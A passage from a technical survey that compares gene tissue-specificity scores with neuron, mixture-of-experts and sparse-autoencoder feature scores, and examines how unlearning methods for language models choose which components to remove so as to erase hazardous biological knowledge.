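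The lists of specific genes changed much more. With a z-score cut-off of 2, Bondhus and colleagues compared the genes specific to brain tissue before and after adding the other 12 regions. The Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.24 without weights and 0.59 with them. For the other tissues, it was 0.65 and 0.78. Weighting clearly helps, but even with it, about 40% of the genes on the brain lists appeared on only one of them. The effects for Tau, TSI and Gini were similar but smaller.

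Weighting also made each gene's z-score more stable as the number of brain regions rose from one to 13. It cut the variance of the changes in z-score by 73.1% for non-brain tissues and by 31.6% for brain tissues. In a control test that used randomly chosen tissues in place of the brain regions, the reductions were below 20% and about zero. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from correcting for similarity and isn't a side effect of using weights.

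*OLIG1* marks a type of cell found only in the brain and spinal cord. The correction raised its z-scores in brain regions other than the cerebellum from 1.56–2.03 to 2.22–2.75, enough to pass the cut-off. It lowered the z-score of *PRSS2*, a gene specific to the pancreas, from 6.38 to 5.40. Bondhus and colleagues attribute such falls to the smaller effective number of tissues, since the 13 brain regions now count as only a few tissues.

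TSI benefited less, probably because of its formula. The table shows results for the ideal brain gene described above, assuming that the 13 regions are identical, so that each has one-thirteenth of the weight of any other tissue.

| Score | One brain region | 13 regions | 13 regions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 1 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| z-score | 6.33 | 1.76 | 6.40 |
| TSI | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

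Weighting reduces the values for all 13 brain regions by the same factor, so the TSI, which is the strongest region's share of the gene's expression, stays at one-thirteenth. With weights, Tau and TSI therefore no longer always rank components in the same order. They still agree among components with the same top group, so a search limited to components that respond most to the hazard corpus would get the same ranking from either.

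Bondhus and colleagues repeated the analysis on single-cell data from zebrafish and mice, where other cell types were over-represented, and found the same pattern. They point out that a tree describes tissues imperfectly, because many tissues mix cells from different lineages. A tree of corpora would have the same problem. For example, a bioinformatics textbook belongs with both biology and code, but a tree has to put it in one place. The tree might also group corpora by layout instead of subject, since neurons respond to both.

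### When the related groups are harmless

Similarity weighting helps when the related groups are all part of the target. A biologist looking for brain genes wants a gene that is active in all 13 brain regions, so counting the other 12 as evidence against the gene is a mistake, which weighting corrects. In a search for hazardous knowledge, the virology corpora are text on which the model should keep working, so they are outside the target. If a component responds to them, that is the best available evidence against removing it, but similarity weighting discounts this evidence because virology resembles the hazard corpus.

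For example, across the ten corpora, a shared component might respond at 8 to the hazard corpus, 6 to any virology corpus and 0 to everything else, while a more specific component might respond at 8, 1 and 0.

| Measure | Shared component | Specific component |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, one virology corpus and eight unrelated | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Tau, four virology corpora and five unrelated | 0.67 | 0.94 |
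| Weighted Tau, four virology corpora and five unrelated | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Hazard response ÷ highest harmless response | 1.33 | 8 |

With one virology corpus, the two components have similar Tau scores, and both pass the common cut-off of 0.85. With four, the shared component clearly fails. Over-representing the near neighbours made it harder to find brain genes, but here it makes components that serve harmless virology easier to reject. Weighting undoes most of this effect, so the shared component passes again. The more closely virology resembles the hazard corpus, the less weight it gets. If the five corpora in the cluster had identical profiles, the shared component's weighted Tau would rise to 0.90.

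Unweighted Tau isn't a good answer either. The shared component is the same in the first two rows, but its score falls from 0.92 to 0.67 only because the second includes more virology corpora. A researcher could get almost any result by choosing how many corpora to include.

The last row of the table doesn't have this problem because it compares the hazard corpus with the worst case, the harmless corpus that produces the strongest response. Adding another harmless corpus can only lower the ratio or leave it unchanged, so adding unrelated text or a second copy of a corpus already in the table can't improve the result.

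Weighting is still useful for the hazard corpora. If a researcher uses two of them, as suggested earlier, a good component should respond to both, so its response to one would count against it when it is scored on the other. Like the brain regions, these corpora are closely related, and it makes sense to merge them. A stricter option is to divide the lowest response to any hazard corpus by the highest response to any harmless one.

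### The fourfold rule

The Human Protein Atlas already uses a worst-case comparison. It calls a gene *enriched* if its level in the highest tissue is at least four times its level in the second highest. A gene that fails this test can still be *group enriched*, if its average level across two to five tissues is at least four times its level in any other tissue, or *enhanced*, if its level in one or several tissues is at least four times the mean.

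A gene also needs at least 1 unit of expression somewhere to count as detected. For genes in these categories, the Atlas reports a tissue specificity score, which is the highest expression divided by the second highest.

The six-corpus example component responds at 8 to the hazard corpus and 4 to general virology. Its ratio is 2, so it isn't enriched, though it would just meet the looser rule that Zhou and colleagues applied to neurons, which requires at least twice the response to any other group. It is group enriched, because its average response to the hazard corpus, virology and general biology is 4.67 and its next strongest response is 1. That label seems right, since this is a biology component that responds most strongly to the hazardous part. Its tau of 0.80 doesn't show which corpora were responsible.

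The enhanced category is less suitable because it uses an average, and its result also depends on how that average is defined. An earlier version of the Human Protein Atlas compares a tissue with the average of all *other* tissues, and the example passes with a ratio of 5. The current description refers to the mean of all tissues, including the tissue itself, which lowers the ratio to 3.

The choice of a fourfold threshold is biologically arbitrary. An older version of the Human Protein Atlas used a fivefold rule, under which the example would no longer be group enriched. For a language model, the right threshold depends partly on how clean the harmless corpora are. If a quarter of the documents in a general virology corpus contain the hazardous knowledge, a component that responds only to that knowledge would respond on average a quarter as strongly to the virology corpus as to the hazard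 corpus, and would only just meet a fourfold rule. With more contamination, the rule would reject the component that the search is meant to find.

The Atlas merges the brain's regions by taking the highest value from any region as the value for the whole brain. It does the same for the intestine, lymphoid tissues and immune cells, which reduces 51 tissues to 37 types. This solves the problem described by Bondhus and colleagues without needing weights. For harmless corpora, taking the maximum is also safer than weighting. If a component responds at 6 to a corpus on vaccine design and at 0 to three other virology corpora, the maximum is still 6, whereas the average of 1.5 would make the component look much more dispensable than it is.

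### Averages that hide the nearest neighbour

SPECS needs the same change, because it averages over the other groups. With equal weights, a gene that is higher in one tissue than in 29 others, and no different from the thirtieth, scores 0.98 and passes the 0.95 cut-off for both tissues. Everaert and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it lets them find genes shared by pairs such as spleen and blood or brain and pituitary. This is a weakness when locating hazardous knowledge. A component that doesn't distinguish hazardous text from virology scores at most 0.90 with six corpora and fails, but it can pass with twelve or more, even if all the added corpora are irrelevant.

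Taking the lowest of the pairwise AUCs avoids this. The component above would get 0.50 no matter how many corpora the table contained. Bioconductor reports both the mean and the lowest AUC for a set of blood cells. In a cluster that probably consists of natural killer cells, the gene *GNLY* has a mean AUC of 0.94, the fourth highest of all 33,694 genes, but its lowest AUC is 0.34, so it tends to be *more* active in at least one other cluster. *PRF1* has a similar mean of 0.95, but its lowest AUC is 0.86. If the genes were components and the other clusters were harmless text, only *PRF1* would be a sensible candidate for removal.

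The ratio and the AUC can each miss a problem that the other reveals. Suppose a component responds at 80 to one hazard document in ten, at 0 to the other nine, and at 2 to every virology document. Its averages are 8 and 2, so it meets the fourfold rule, but a random hazard document produces a stronger response than a random virology document only 10% of the time. Conversely, a component that always responds at 8.1 to hazardous text and 8.0 to virology has an AUC of 1, yet it is almost equally active on both. It might still be useful for monitoring if the difference held up on new documents, but switching it off would probably harm virology knowledge as much as hazardous knowledge.

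Worst-case comparisons can make a good component look bad when the harmless corpora are small, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. A more serious problem is that the search may find nothing when groups are closely related. In the Human Protein Atlas, the testis has 937 enriched genes, but the cervix and vagina, which have similar tissue to each other, have none. They have 40 and 34 group-enriched genes, respectively. The tongue, which is largely muscle, has only three enriched genes and 226 group-enriched ones. Hazardous biology may be similarly close to ordinary virology.

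A newer edition of Bioconductor's *Marker gene detection* calls ranking by the minimum a "high-risk, high-reward approach" and gives an example of what it can miss. Some immune cells carry the protein CD4, some carry CD8, some carry both and some carry neither. The cells with both are a distinct type, but only the combination of the two genes identifies them. Neither gene is specific to them, because each is also active in another type.

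Hazardous knowledge could well be like this. A model might have one component for a family of viruses and another for methods of growing them. Ordinary virology needs both, and the danger might lie in using them together. Scoring components one at a time would miss this combination, and lowering the cut-off until some components passed would only select ones that harmless virology also uses. An empty list is therefore useful for unlearning, because it suggests that removing single components of that kind would be the wrong method. A monitor can still use these components by checking whether both are active in the same document.

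## Scores developed for neurons and experts

Researchers who study neural networks have developed their own specificity scores, most of which closely resemble the genomic ones. One ranks components exactly as Tau does, another is Shannon entropy applied to activation frequencies, and a third is expression enrichment (EE) under a different name. The newer scores also handle cases that don't arise with genes, such as negative responses and neurons that run only when a router selects their expert.

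### The class selectivity index

An early example comes from networks that classify images, where the groups are classes of picture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored each unit with

selectivity = (M − m) / (M + m)

where M is the unit's mean activation on its strongest class and m is its mean over all the other classes. They adapted the formula from neuroscience, which uses similar indices for cells that prefer one stimulus. The index is 0 if the unit's mean is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. For the example component (8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0), M is 8 and m is 1.6, which gives 0.67.

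This is Tau on a different scale. If all classes have equal weight, Tau is 1 − m/M, and therefore

selectivity = Tau / (2 − Tau)

A Tau of 0.80 always becomes 0.67, and the two scores always rank components in the same order.

Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low selectivity score. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about an input's class, across all classes. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as when batch normalization, a common training technique, lowered the units' selectivity but raised their mutual information.

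### High selectivity with low precision

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several such measures on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The comparison used the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. One measure was a version of the selectivity index in which m is the mean over all images outside the class. Another was precision, the share of a unit's most active images that belong to a single class.

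The hidden unit with the highest selectivity scored 0.94, but only 11% of its 100 most active images belonged to its class. This is possible because selectivity compares mean activations over all images, while precision counts only the top 100. A selectivity of 0.94 means that the unit's mean activation for its class is about 32 times its mean for the other images. But a typical class has only about 700 images and the other classes have about 720,000, so a tiny fraction of the other images can fill most of the top 100.

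Suppose all 700 images in the class produce an activation of 32, while 1% of the other images produce 100 and the rest produce 0, for a mean of 1. The selectivity is then 31/33, or 0.94. Yet 7,200 images from other classes activate the unit more strongly than any image from its own class, so they would fill the top 100.

Gale and colleagues constructed two more extreme cases. A unit that responds to only one image has a selectivity of 1, even though it misses the rest of that image's class. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but always slightly more to one class, has a selectivity of only 0.06 but a precision of 1.

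High precision can be misleading too. For another AlexNet unit, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images, and 72 of the others didn't activate the unit at all. For a language model, it would make sense to check both a component's mean response to the hazard corpus and which documents activate it most strongly.

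High selectivity is also easy to reach with 1,000 classes. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 units had a precision above 0.9. One unit had a selectivity of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, because a single strong class hardly changes the mean of the other 999. Similarly, a strong response to virology would hardly change an average over hundreds of harmless corpora.

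### Entropy of activation frequencies

Language models have a standard score of their own, Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE). Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it to find neurons that serve one human language. It has five steps:

1. Run text in each language through the model and record the share of tokens on which each neuron's activation is above zero. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
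2. Divide each neuron's frequencies by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy of the result.
4. Pool the frequencies of all neurons in all languages and find the 95th percentile. Discard any neuron that doesn't exceed this value in at least one language.
5. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons, and assign each to every language in which it exceeds the threshold from step 4.

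Steps 2 and 3 calculate the same entropy that Schug and colleagues calculated for genes, using activation frequency instead of expression. The filter and the 1% cut are additions to that method. The table shows how they work on three invented neurons and seven languages, with the 51.5% threshold that Tang and colleagues report for LLaMA-2 70B.

| Neuron | Chinese | Japanese | Each of five others | Entropy | Passes the filter for |
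|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60% | 10% | 10% | 2.29 bits | Chinese |
| E | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2.29 bits | None |
| F | 60% | 60% | 5% | 1.89 bits | Chinese and Japanese |

D and E have the same entropy, so LAPE needs the filter to remove E. The filter would also reject the ideal component from the opening example, which is active on 6% of hazard tokens and no other tokens. Its entropy is 0, the best possible, but 6% is far below the threshold. With SAE features the threshold would be much lower, since most features rarely fire, but the filter would still remove the ones that fire least often.

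F has lower entropy than D, so LAPE ranks it as more specific even though it doesn't distinguish Chinese from Japanese. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them. Such neurons are common. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons, but the totals for the seven languages add up to 34,527, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. *Language Arithmetics* applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and found 290 neurons shared by Swedish and Danish, about 75% of each language's list.

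If hazardous biology is as close to general virology as Swedish is to Danish, most of the components LAPE assigned to the hazard corpus would also be used for virology.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to programming languages and notes that LAPE's results depend heavily on its thresholds. The activity threshold was 53.1% in one model and 55.4% in another.

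Tang and colleagues tried the same entropy on mean activations instead of frequencies, but switching off the neurons selected this way also harmed performance in other languages. One possible reason is that mean activations in LLaMA-2, unlike frequencies, can be negative, which makes the entropy invalid.

### Adding the highest frequency

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) revised LAPE by putting activity into the score itself:

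score = entropy − λ × highest activation frequency

A low score again means high specificity. The constant λ sets the weight given to activity, and the method sets λ automatically so that neurons active in every language don't qualify. With λ at 1, neuron D scores 1.69 and neuron E scores 2.23, so D, the more active neuron, now ranks as more specific. The base of the logarithm matters in this version because changing it rescales the entropy but not the frequency.

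The revision also counts the languages in which a neuron exceeds an activity threshold. A neuron is "language-specific" if it does so in one language, "language-related" if in several but not all, and "general" if in every language. This count is the k in the genomic score Counts, and the three classes resemble the Human Protein Atlas's enriched, group-enriched and low-specificity genes. Neuron F would now be language-related. In a search for hazardous knowledge, this classification could be more useful than the revised score because it separates components that are also used for virology from those that aren't.

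### Comparing whole distributions

Both versions of LAPE treat a neuron as either on or off. Suppose a neuron's activation is always about 1 on English text and about 5 on French text. It is active on every token in both languages, so its entropy is as high as possible, even though you can always tell the language from its activation value.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, compares the full range of activations instead. Its method, DLN, builds a histogram of each neuron's activations in each language and measures how much each pair of histograms overlaps:

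overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

Here p and q are the distributions of the activation v in the two languages. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

DLN then divides the languages into two clusters so that the largest overlap between a language in one cluster and a language in the other is as small as possible. The smaller cluster, which may contain just one language, becomes the neuron's set of languages. DLN keeps the neuron if the largest overlap between the clusters is below a threshold, set at the lowest 1% in the main tests.

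Among genomic metrics, the lowest pairwise AUC is the most similar to this overlap measure, because both score a component by the pair of groups it separates least well. But overlap doesn't capture direction, so a neuron with unusually low activation in one language qualifies as easily as one with unusually high activation. The genomic method ROKU has the same property. A search for components that respond to hazardous text would need to check direction separately.

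To test the selected neurons, the DLN paper replaced their activations on text in the target language with their mean activations on other languages. It then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language. Selectivity in this test is the increase in prediction error on the target languages divided by the increase on the others. The table shows how many times higher DLN's selectivity was than the other methods' when all methods selected the same number of neurons.

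| Model | Compared with LAPE | Compared with revised LAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–8 times | 1.1–1.9 times |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18–32 times | 2.6–3.5 times |

On Llama, most of the improvement over LAPE therefore seems to come from the much simpler change of including the highest activation frequency. DLN's extra advantage is clearer on SmolLM3. When the DLN paper moved the activations of randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations, the damage was only about 1% as large, so the size of the shift alone doesn't explain the damage.

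The two approaches differ most on English. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and suggested that a model's dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The DLN paper offers another explanation. Of the English neurons it found, 63–72% had a negative mean activation on English text, so a method that counts positive activations would miss them. The DLN paper tested different models, so this may not fully explain the LLaMA-2 result.

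DLN found hardly any neurons associated only with Chinese. In Llama, 93% of the neurons it associated with Chinese were also associated with another language, most often Japanese.

On Wikipedia text in Llama, neurons that both LAPE and DLN selected were more selective than those only one method selected. Their selectivity was 203, compared with 75 for neurons only DLN selected and 5 for those only LAPE selected. Unlike Tau and TSI, LAPE and DLN use different properties of the activations.

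DLN has only been tested on dense neurons, and it would probably work badly for SAE features when computed over individual tokens. The component that fires on 6% of hazard tokens and on nothing else has zero activation on the other 94%, so its distributions on hazardous and harmless text overlap by 94%. As with SPECS, comparing whole documents would avoid this.

### Language or script

All these methods depend on the group labels, and a label can cover more than one property. Hindi text, for example, is usually written in the Devanagari script. A neuron that responds only to Hindi text could be specific to the language or to the script, and no specificity score can distinguish the two.

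Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated script from language by rewriting sentences in Latin letters. They used LAPE to find language-associated neurons and SAE features for each version, and compared the lists. If the components represented the language itself, the lists should have been similar.

For languages with non-Latin scripts, the Jaccard index between the original and rewritten lists was mostly below 0.3, and between the rewritten and English lists it was close to zero. Even removing the accents from rewritten Hindi changed most of the list. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, and the index often stayed above 0.7 in Chinese, Japanese, Thai and other languages with distinctive scripts. Some languages in Latin script had lower values, especially for SAE features.

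The shuffling result shows that the lists don't change this much whenever the text changes. Verma and colleagues call the lists for the two scripts "near-disjoint", which is slightly too strong, because two lists of equal length with a Jaccard index of 0.3 still share 46% of their members. With an index of 0.7, they share 82%.

Changing the script also changes the tokens, so some difference between the neuron lists is inevitable in the early layers, but the difference persisted in later layers. In the smallest model, the similarity between the lists peaked at only about 0.3, around the ninth layer. Larger models that understood the rewritten text better showed the same separation. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the letters from that of the tokens, but both are properties of the written form, not of the language.

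*Language Arithmetics* found a pattern that fits this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B had 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, but only about 380 for Swedish. The non-Latin-script languages also shared few neurons with the Latin-script ones.

A hazard corpus made of research papers has the same kind of confound. Adding a second hazard corpus from another source only partly fixes this, because its content will differ too. Verma and colleagues instead rewrote the same documents in another form, which keeps the content nearly fixed. A researcher could similarly rewrite the papers as plain-language notes and keep only the components that respond to both versions. Ordinary virology papers would provide the opposite check, since they have the same form but harmless content. The components that remain may also matter more, because interventions by Verma and colleagues suggest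 that text generation depends most on units that still respond when the surface form changes.

### Scoring a whole expert

The simplest way to measure how an expert in a mixture-of-experts model responds is to count the tokens it receives. But common words dominate ordinary text, so an expert can receive mostly common words without specializing in them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) therefore compares each expert with the average expert in its layer.

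They first sort the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. For each expert, they calculate the share of its tokens in each cluster, P, and average these shares over all experts in the layer to get Q. The specialization score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

score = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is the entropy in bits. A score of 0 means the expert matches the layer average, and 1 means the two share no clusters.

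The formula resembles the genomic Jensen-Shannon score, but it compares an expert with its layer rather than with an ideal row, so its purpose is closer to that of EE and PEM.

Suppose 90% of a layer's tokens are common words and 10% are chemical terms. An expert that receives the same mixture has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which looks fairly specific, but its specialization score is 0. Another expert receives half its tokens from each cluster. Its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two clusters, but its specialization score is 0.15 because chemical terms are five times as common among its tokens as in the whole layer.

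An expert that receives few tokens can score highly by chance. If 5,000 clusters were equally common, an expert that received 100 random tokens would score about 0.93, because it would miss nearly all the clusters. Herbst and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average score of a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from Q. Any score for rare SAE features could use a similar correction.

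They calculate the score for the tokens that an expert receives and again for the tokens that its output makes more likely. The two can differ greatly, as in these three experts from the model OLMoE-1B-7B:

| Apparent role | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
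| Rules of role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Parts of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The role-playing expert mostly receives ordinary words such as "and", "of" and "into", but they come from texts about games, and the expert promotes words such as "spell" and "raid". An expert for a hazardous subject could work in the same way, and a list of the words it receives would look harmless. Counting tokens by the corpus they come from, as the benchmark DBES does, should still detect such an expert.

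Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects, partly because scores are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But much of this increase is automatic. Merging clusters can never raise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so finer clusters tend to give higher scores whatever the expert does. Subtracting the random baseline doesn't remove this effect. The examples of what individual experts promote are better evidence for narrow tasks than the rise in the score.

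### Neurons that share an expert

Overlap scores for neurons inside experts also need to be corrected for shared experts. Zhou and colleagues found 58–74% overlap within a group of text, compared with 6% for random picks. But the top tenth of a layer's experts held 42–74% of the top neurons on average, depending on the model, so two sets of documents that merely used the same experts would share many top neurons by chance.

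For example, each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, so the top 6.25% is 6,144 neurons. If every selection took 384 neurons from each of the same 16 experts, it would include half of each expert's neurons. Two such selections made at random would share 50% of their neurons, not 6.25%.

Zhou and colleagues calculate this baseline from the actual number of neurons that each expert contributes:

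expected overlap = (1/k) × Σ (c₁ × c₂ / N)

Here k is the number of selected neurons, N is the number of neurons in each expert, and c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of the expert's neurons in the first and second selections. The sum covers all experts in the layer.

| Model | Observed overlap | Expected from shared experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 37.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 17.7% |

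The observed overlap was higher than expected in every layer and for every group of text, by an average of 22 to 40 percentage points depending on the model. Individual neurons, not just the experts that contain them, are therefore consistent across documents. But for Qwen3, more than half of the observed overlap could come from shared experts alone, so the 6% baseline made the result look stronger than it was.

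They also checked whether routing could explain the differences *between* groups. If it did, each expert's neurons would keep the same order of importance for every group, and only the number selected from each expert would change. In Qwen3, the top neurons of two different groups would then overlap by 28.9% on average. The actual overlap was 16.3%, so the important neurons differ between kinds of text even within the experts they share.

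Like script, vocabulary is a possible confound, because medical texts contain medical words. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in all nine groups and in both halves of each. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, but they made up 9–16% of the text. The gap between same-group and different-group overlap was still 74–91% of its original size. The same common token activates different neurons in different contexts, so these neurons aren't simply detecting a subject's vocabulary. The gap also remained when they compared only multiple-choice texts or only free text, so format doesn't explain it either.

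Zhou and colleagues identify which experts favour a domain by counting exclusive neurons, which are those in the top set for only one domain. An expert's enrichment for a domain is the domain's share of the expert's exclusive neurons divided by its share of all exclusive neurons in the layer. This is the same as the genomic EE, with experts as rows, domains as columns and numbers of exclusive neurons as responses. If 20 of an expert's 50 exclusive neurons are medical, and 10% of the layer's exclusive neurons are medical, the expert's enrichment for medicine is 0.4/0.1, or 4.

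An expert counts as enriched if this value is above 1 and passes a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. Across experts, enrichment also correlates with the router's preference for the domain on new text, with a median rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.67, depending on the model. But a threshold of 1 is much looser than the Human Protein Atlas's fourfold rule, and even an enrichment of 4 doesn't make an expert safe to delete. In the example, 30 of the expert's 50 exclusive neurons belong to other domains.

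## Scores that choose what to change in unlearning

Researchers who unlearn hazardous knowledge by changing particular components need a score to choose those components. Most choose SAE features, and they usually compare only two bodies of text, the forget set (the hazard corpus) and the retain set. With only two groups, Tau, TSI and most other specificity scores give the same ranking, so the choice of retain set matters more than the choice of score.

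### Filtering by frequency

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, developed an early rule based on how often features activate. Karvonen and colleagues use it in SAEBench, where it has four steps:

1. Measure the share of tokens on which each feature is active, separately for the forget set and the retain set. Each set has about a million tokens.
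2. Discard every feature whose share on the retain set is above a threshold, either 0.1% or 1%.
3. Of the rest, keep the 10 or 20 features that are active most often on the forget set.
4. Whenever one of these features activates, replace its value with a negative number.

Negative values are used because Farrell and colleagues found that setting features to zero had little effect.

In the opening example, Component B responds to any virology text (12% of hazard tokens, 1% of Wikipedia tokens), and C responds only to hazardous text (6% and 0%). If Wikipedia is the retain set and the threshold is 1%, B just passes and ranks above C. With a threshold of 0.1%, only C passes. But a general virology feature that fired on 0.05% of Wikipedia tokens would pass both thresholds, and it could fire that rarely because little of Wikipedia is about virology.

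The third step ranks features without regard to specificity, so a feature active on 30% of hazard tokens and 0.9% of retain tokens would rank above one active on 6% and 0%.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same rule with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01%, and biology texts as the retain set. One version of the method sets the selected features to a negative value. Another leaves them unchanged and, when any of them is active enough, changes a single other feature associated with refusing requests. In this second version, the selected features only need to be active on hazardous text, which is a weaker requirement than storing the knowledge.

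### Ratios and differences

Frequency ignores how strongly a feature responds. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore use squared activations in a method called Dynamic SAE Guardrails:

importance ratio = mean squared activation on the forget set / mean squared activation on the retain set

In their main biology test, they keep the features in the top 5% by this ratio, then select those with the highest mean squared activation on the forget set. They got the best results with 10 to 20 features.

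Muhamed and colleagues justify squaring with a simplified model in which a feature changes the network's output in proportion to its activation. In that model, the effect of setting the feature to zero is proportional to its mean squared activation. The constant of proportionality differs between features, but it cancels in the ratio because the numerator and denominator describe the same feature. It doesn't cancel in the second step, which compares different features, so a strongly active feature with little influence on the output can outrank a less active feature with more influence. They acknowledge that activation strength alone may not rank features by influence.

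The second step matters a lot because the top 5% of the SAE's roughly 16,000 features is still about 800 features. Filtering by the ratio removes the clearly unspecific features, and the second step selects the 20 of those 800 that respond most strongly to hazardous text as the ones to change.

The justification also does not match the intervention. The method sets the selected features to a large negative value, −c, instead of zero, on every token of a flagged text. In the same simplified model, the effect is then proportional to the mean of (activation + c)². Suppose a feature always has an activation of 10 on hazardous text and 1 on harmless text. Its importance ratio is 100, but with c = 100 the two effects differ by a factor of only 110²/101², or 1.19. The main protection for harmless text is therefore the rule for flagging a query.

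Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, use the same ratio, but to guide changes to the model's weights. They select the highest-scoring features on the forget set from those that pass the ratio test, and also the lowest-scoring features. Training pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards the directions of the low-scoring features and penalises weight changes outside the directions of the high-scoring ones. They use 1,024 features, a sixteenth of the SAE, which is far more than a search for a few specific components would select.

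Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, combine frequency and strength:

count difference = active tokens in the forget set − active tokens in the retain set

activation ratio = total activation on the forget set / (total activation on the retain set + a small constant)

CRISP takes the features with the largest count differences, then removes those whose activation ratio is below a threshold. It fine-tunes the model so that the remaining features stop responding to hazardous text. Both formulas use totals, so the corpora must be similar in size. If a feature is active on 12% of forget tokens and 8% of retain tokens, its count difference is positive for equal corpora but negative if the retain set is twice as large. For biology, Ashuach and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling 5,000 documents from each set and cutting each document to at most 1,000 characters.

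*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) uses the simplest rule to unlearn facts about fictional authors. It ranks features by their mean activation on the forget set minus their mean activation on the retain set, then weakens the top 50 to 500.

Three invented features show how much these rules can disagree:

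| Feature | Active on hazard tokens | Active on retain tokens | Activation when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20% | 0.8% | 1 |
| H | 2% | 0.01% | 5 |
| J | 50% | 25% | 1 |

J responds to harmless text half as often as to hazardous text. Suppose it therefore fails any ratio-based test, while G and H pass.

| Rule | Order of selection |
|---|---|
| Frequency filter at 1%, then hazard frequency | G, H |
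| Ratio of squared activations, then hazard strength | H, G |
| Count difference, then activation ratio | G, H |
| Difference of means | J, G, H |
| Tau, from mean activations | H, G, J |

The difference of means ranks J first, although J is the least specific of the three. CRISP also ranks J first in its initial step, then removes it. If that step selected only one feature, removing J would leave no features, while the frequency rule would still select G. Filtering before ranking avoids this problem.

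### What two corpora can distinguish

None of these methods uses Tau or another genomic score. Swapping one score for another would change little, because most of these scores rank components identically when there are only two corpora. The table shows their values when a feature's response to the forget set is r times its response to the retain set.

| r | Tau = 1 − 1/r | TSI = r/(r + 1) | Selectivity index = (r − 1)/(r + 1) | z-score |
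|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The z-score is 0.71 for any two unequal responses. The other scores differ only in scale, so a threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the others. For example, requiring a ratio of at least 3 is the same as requiring a Tau of at least 0.67, a TSI of at least 0.75 or a selectivity index of at least 0.50.

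Another reason the rules in the previous example disagree is that they measure the response differently. The feature in the earlier example fires often but weakly on hazardous text, and rarely but strongly on virology. It looked specific to hazardous text by frequency but not by mean activation. By mean squared activation its ratio is 0.1, so it looks specific to harmless text instead.

The rules also differ in how much weight they give to a feature's level of activation. A pure ratio doesn't depend on this level, so every feature that is silent on the retain set ties at a Tau of 1, including one that fired three times by accident. CRISP's small constant breaks these ties in favour of features with more total activation on the forget set. Ranking features by how often or how strongly they fire on hazardous text favours the more active ones even more.

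Scores that use the spread across individual documents, such as SPECS, can also give a different order. Otherwise, the choice of score starts to matter only with a third corpus. Suppose two features both respond at 8 to the hazard corpus and 1 to Wikipedia. Both have a Tau of 0.875, and no formula could tell them apart from these two values. If one responds at 1 to general virology and the other at 8, adding virology leaves the first feature's Tau at 0.875 and lowers the second's to 0.44.

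### Scores for heads and weights

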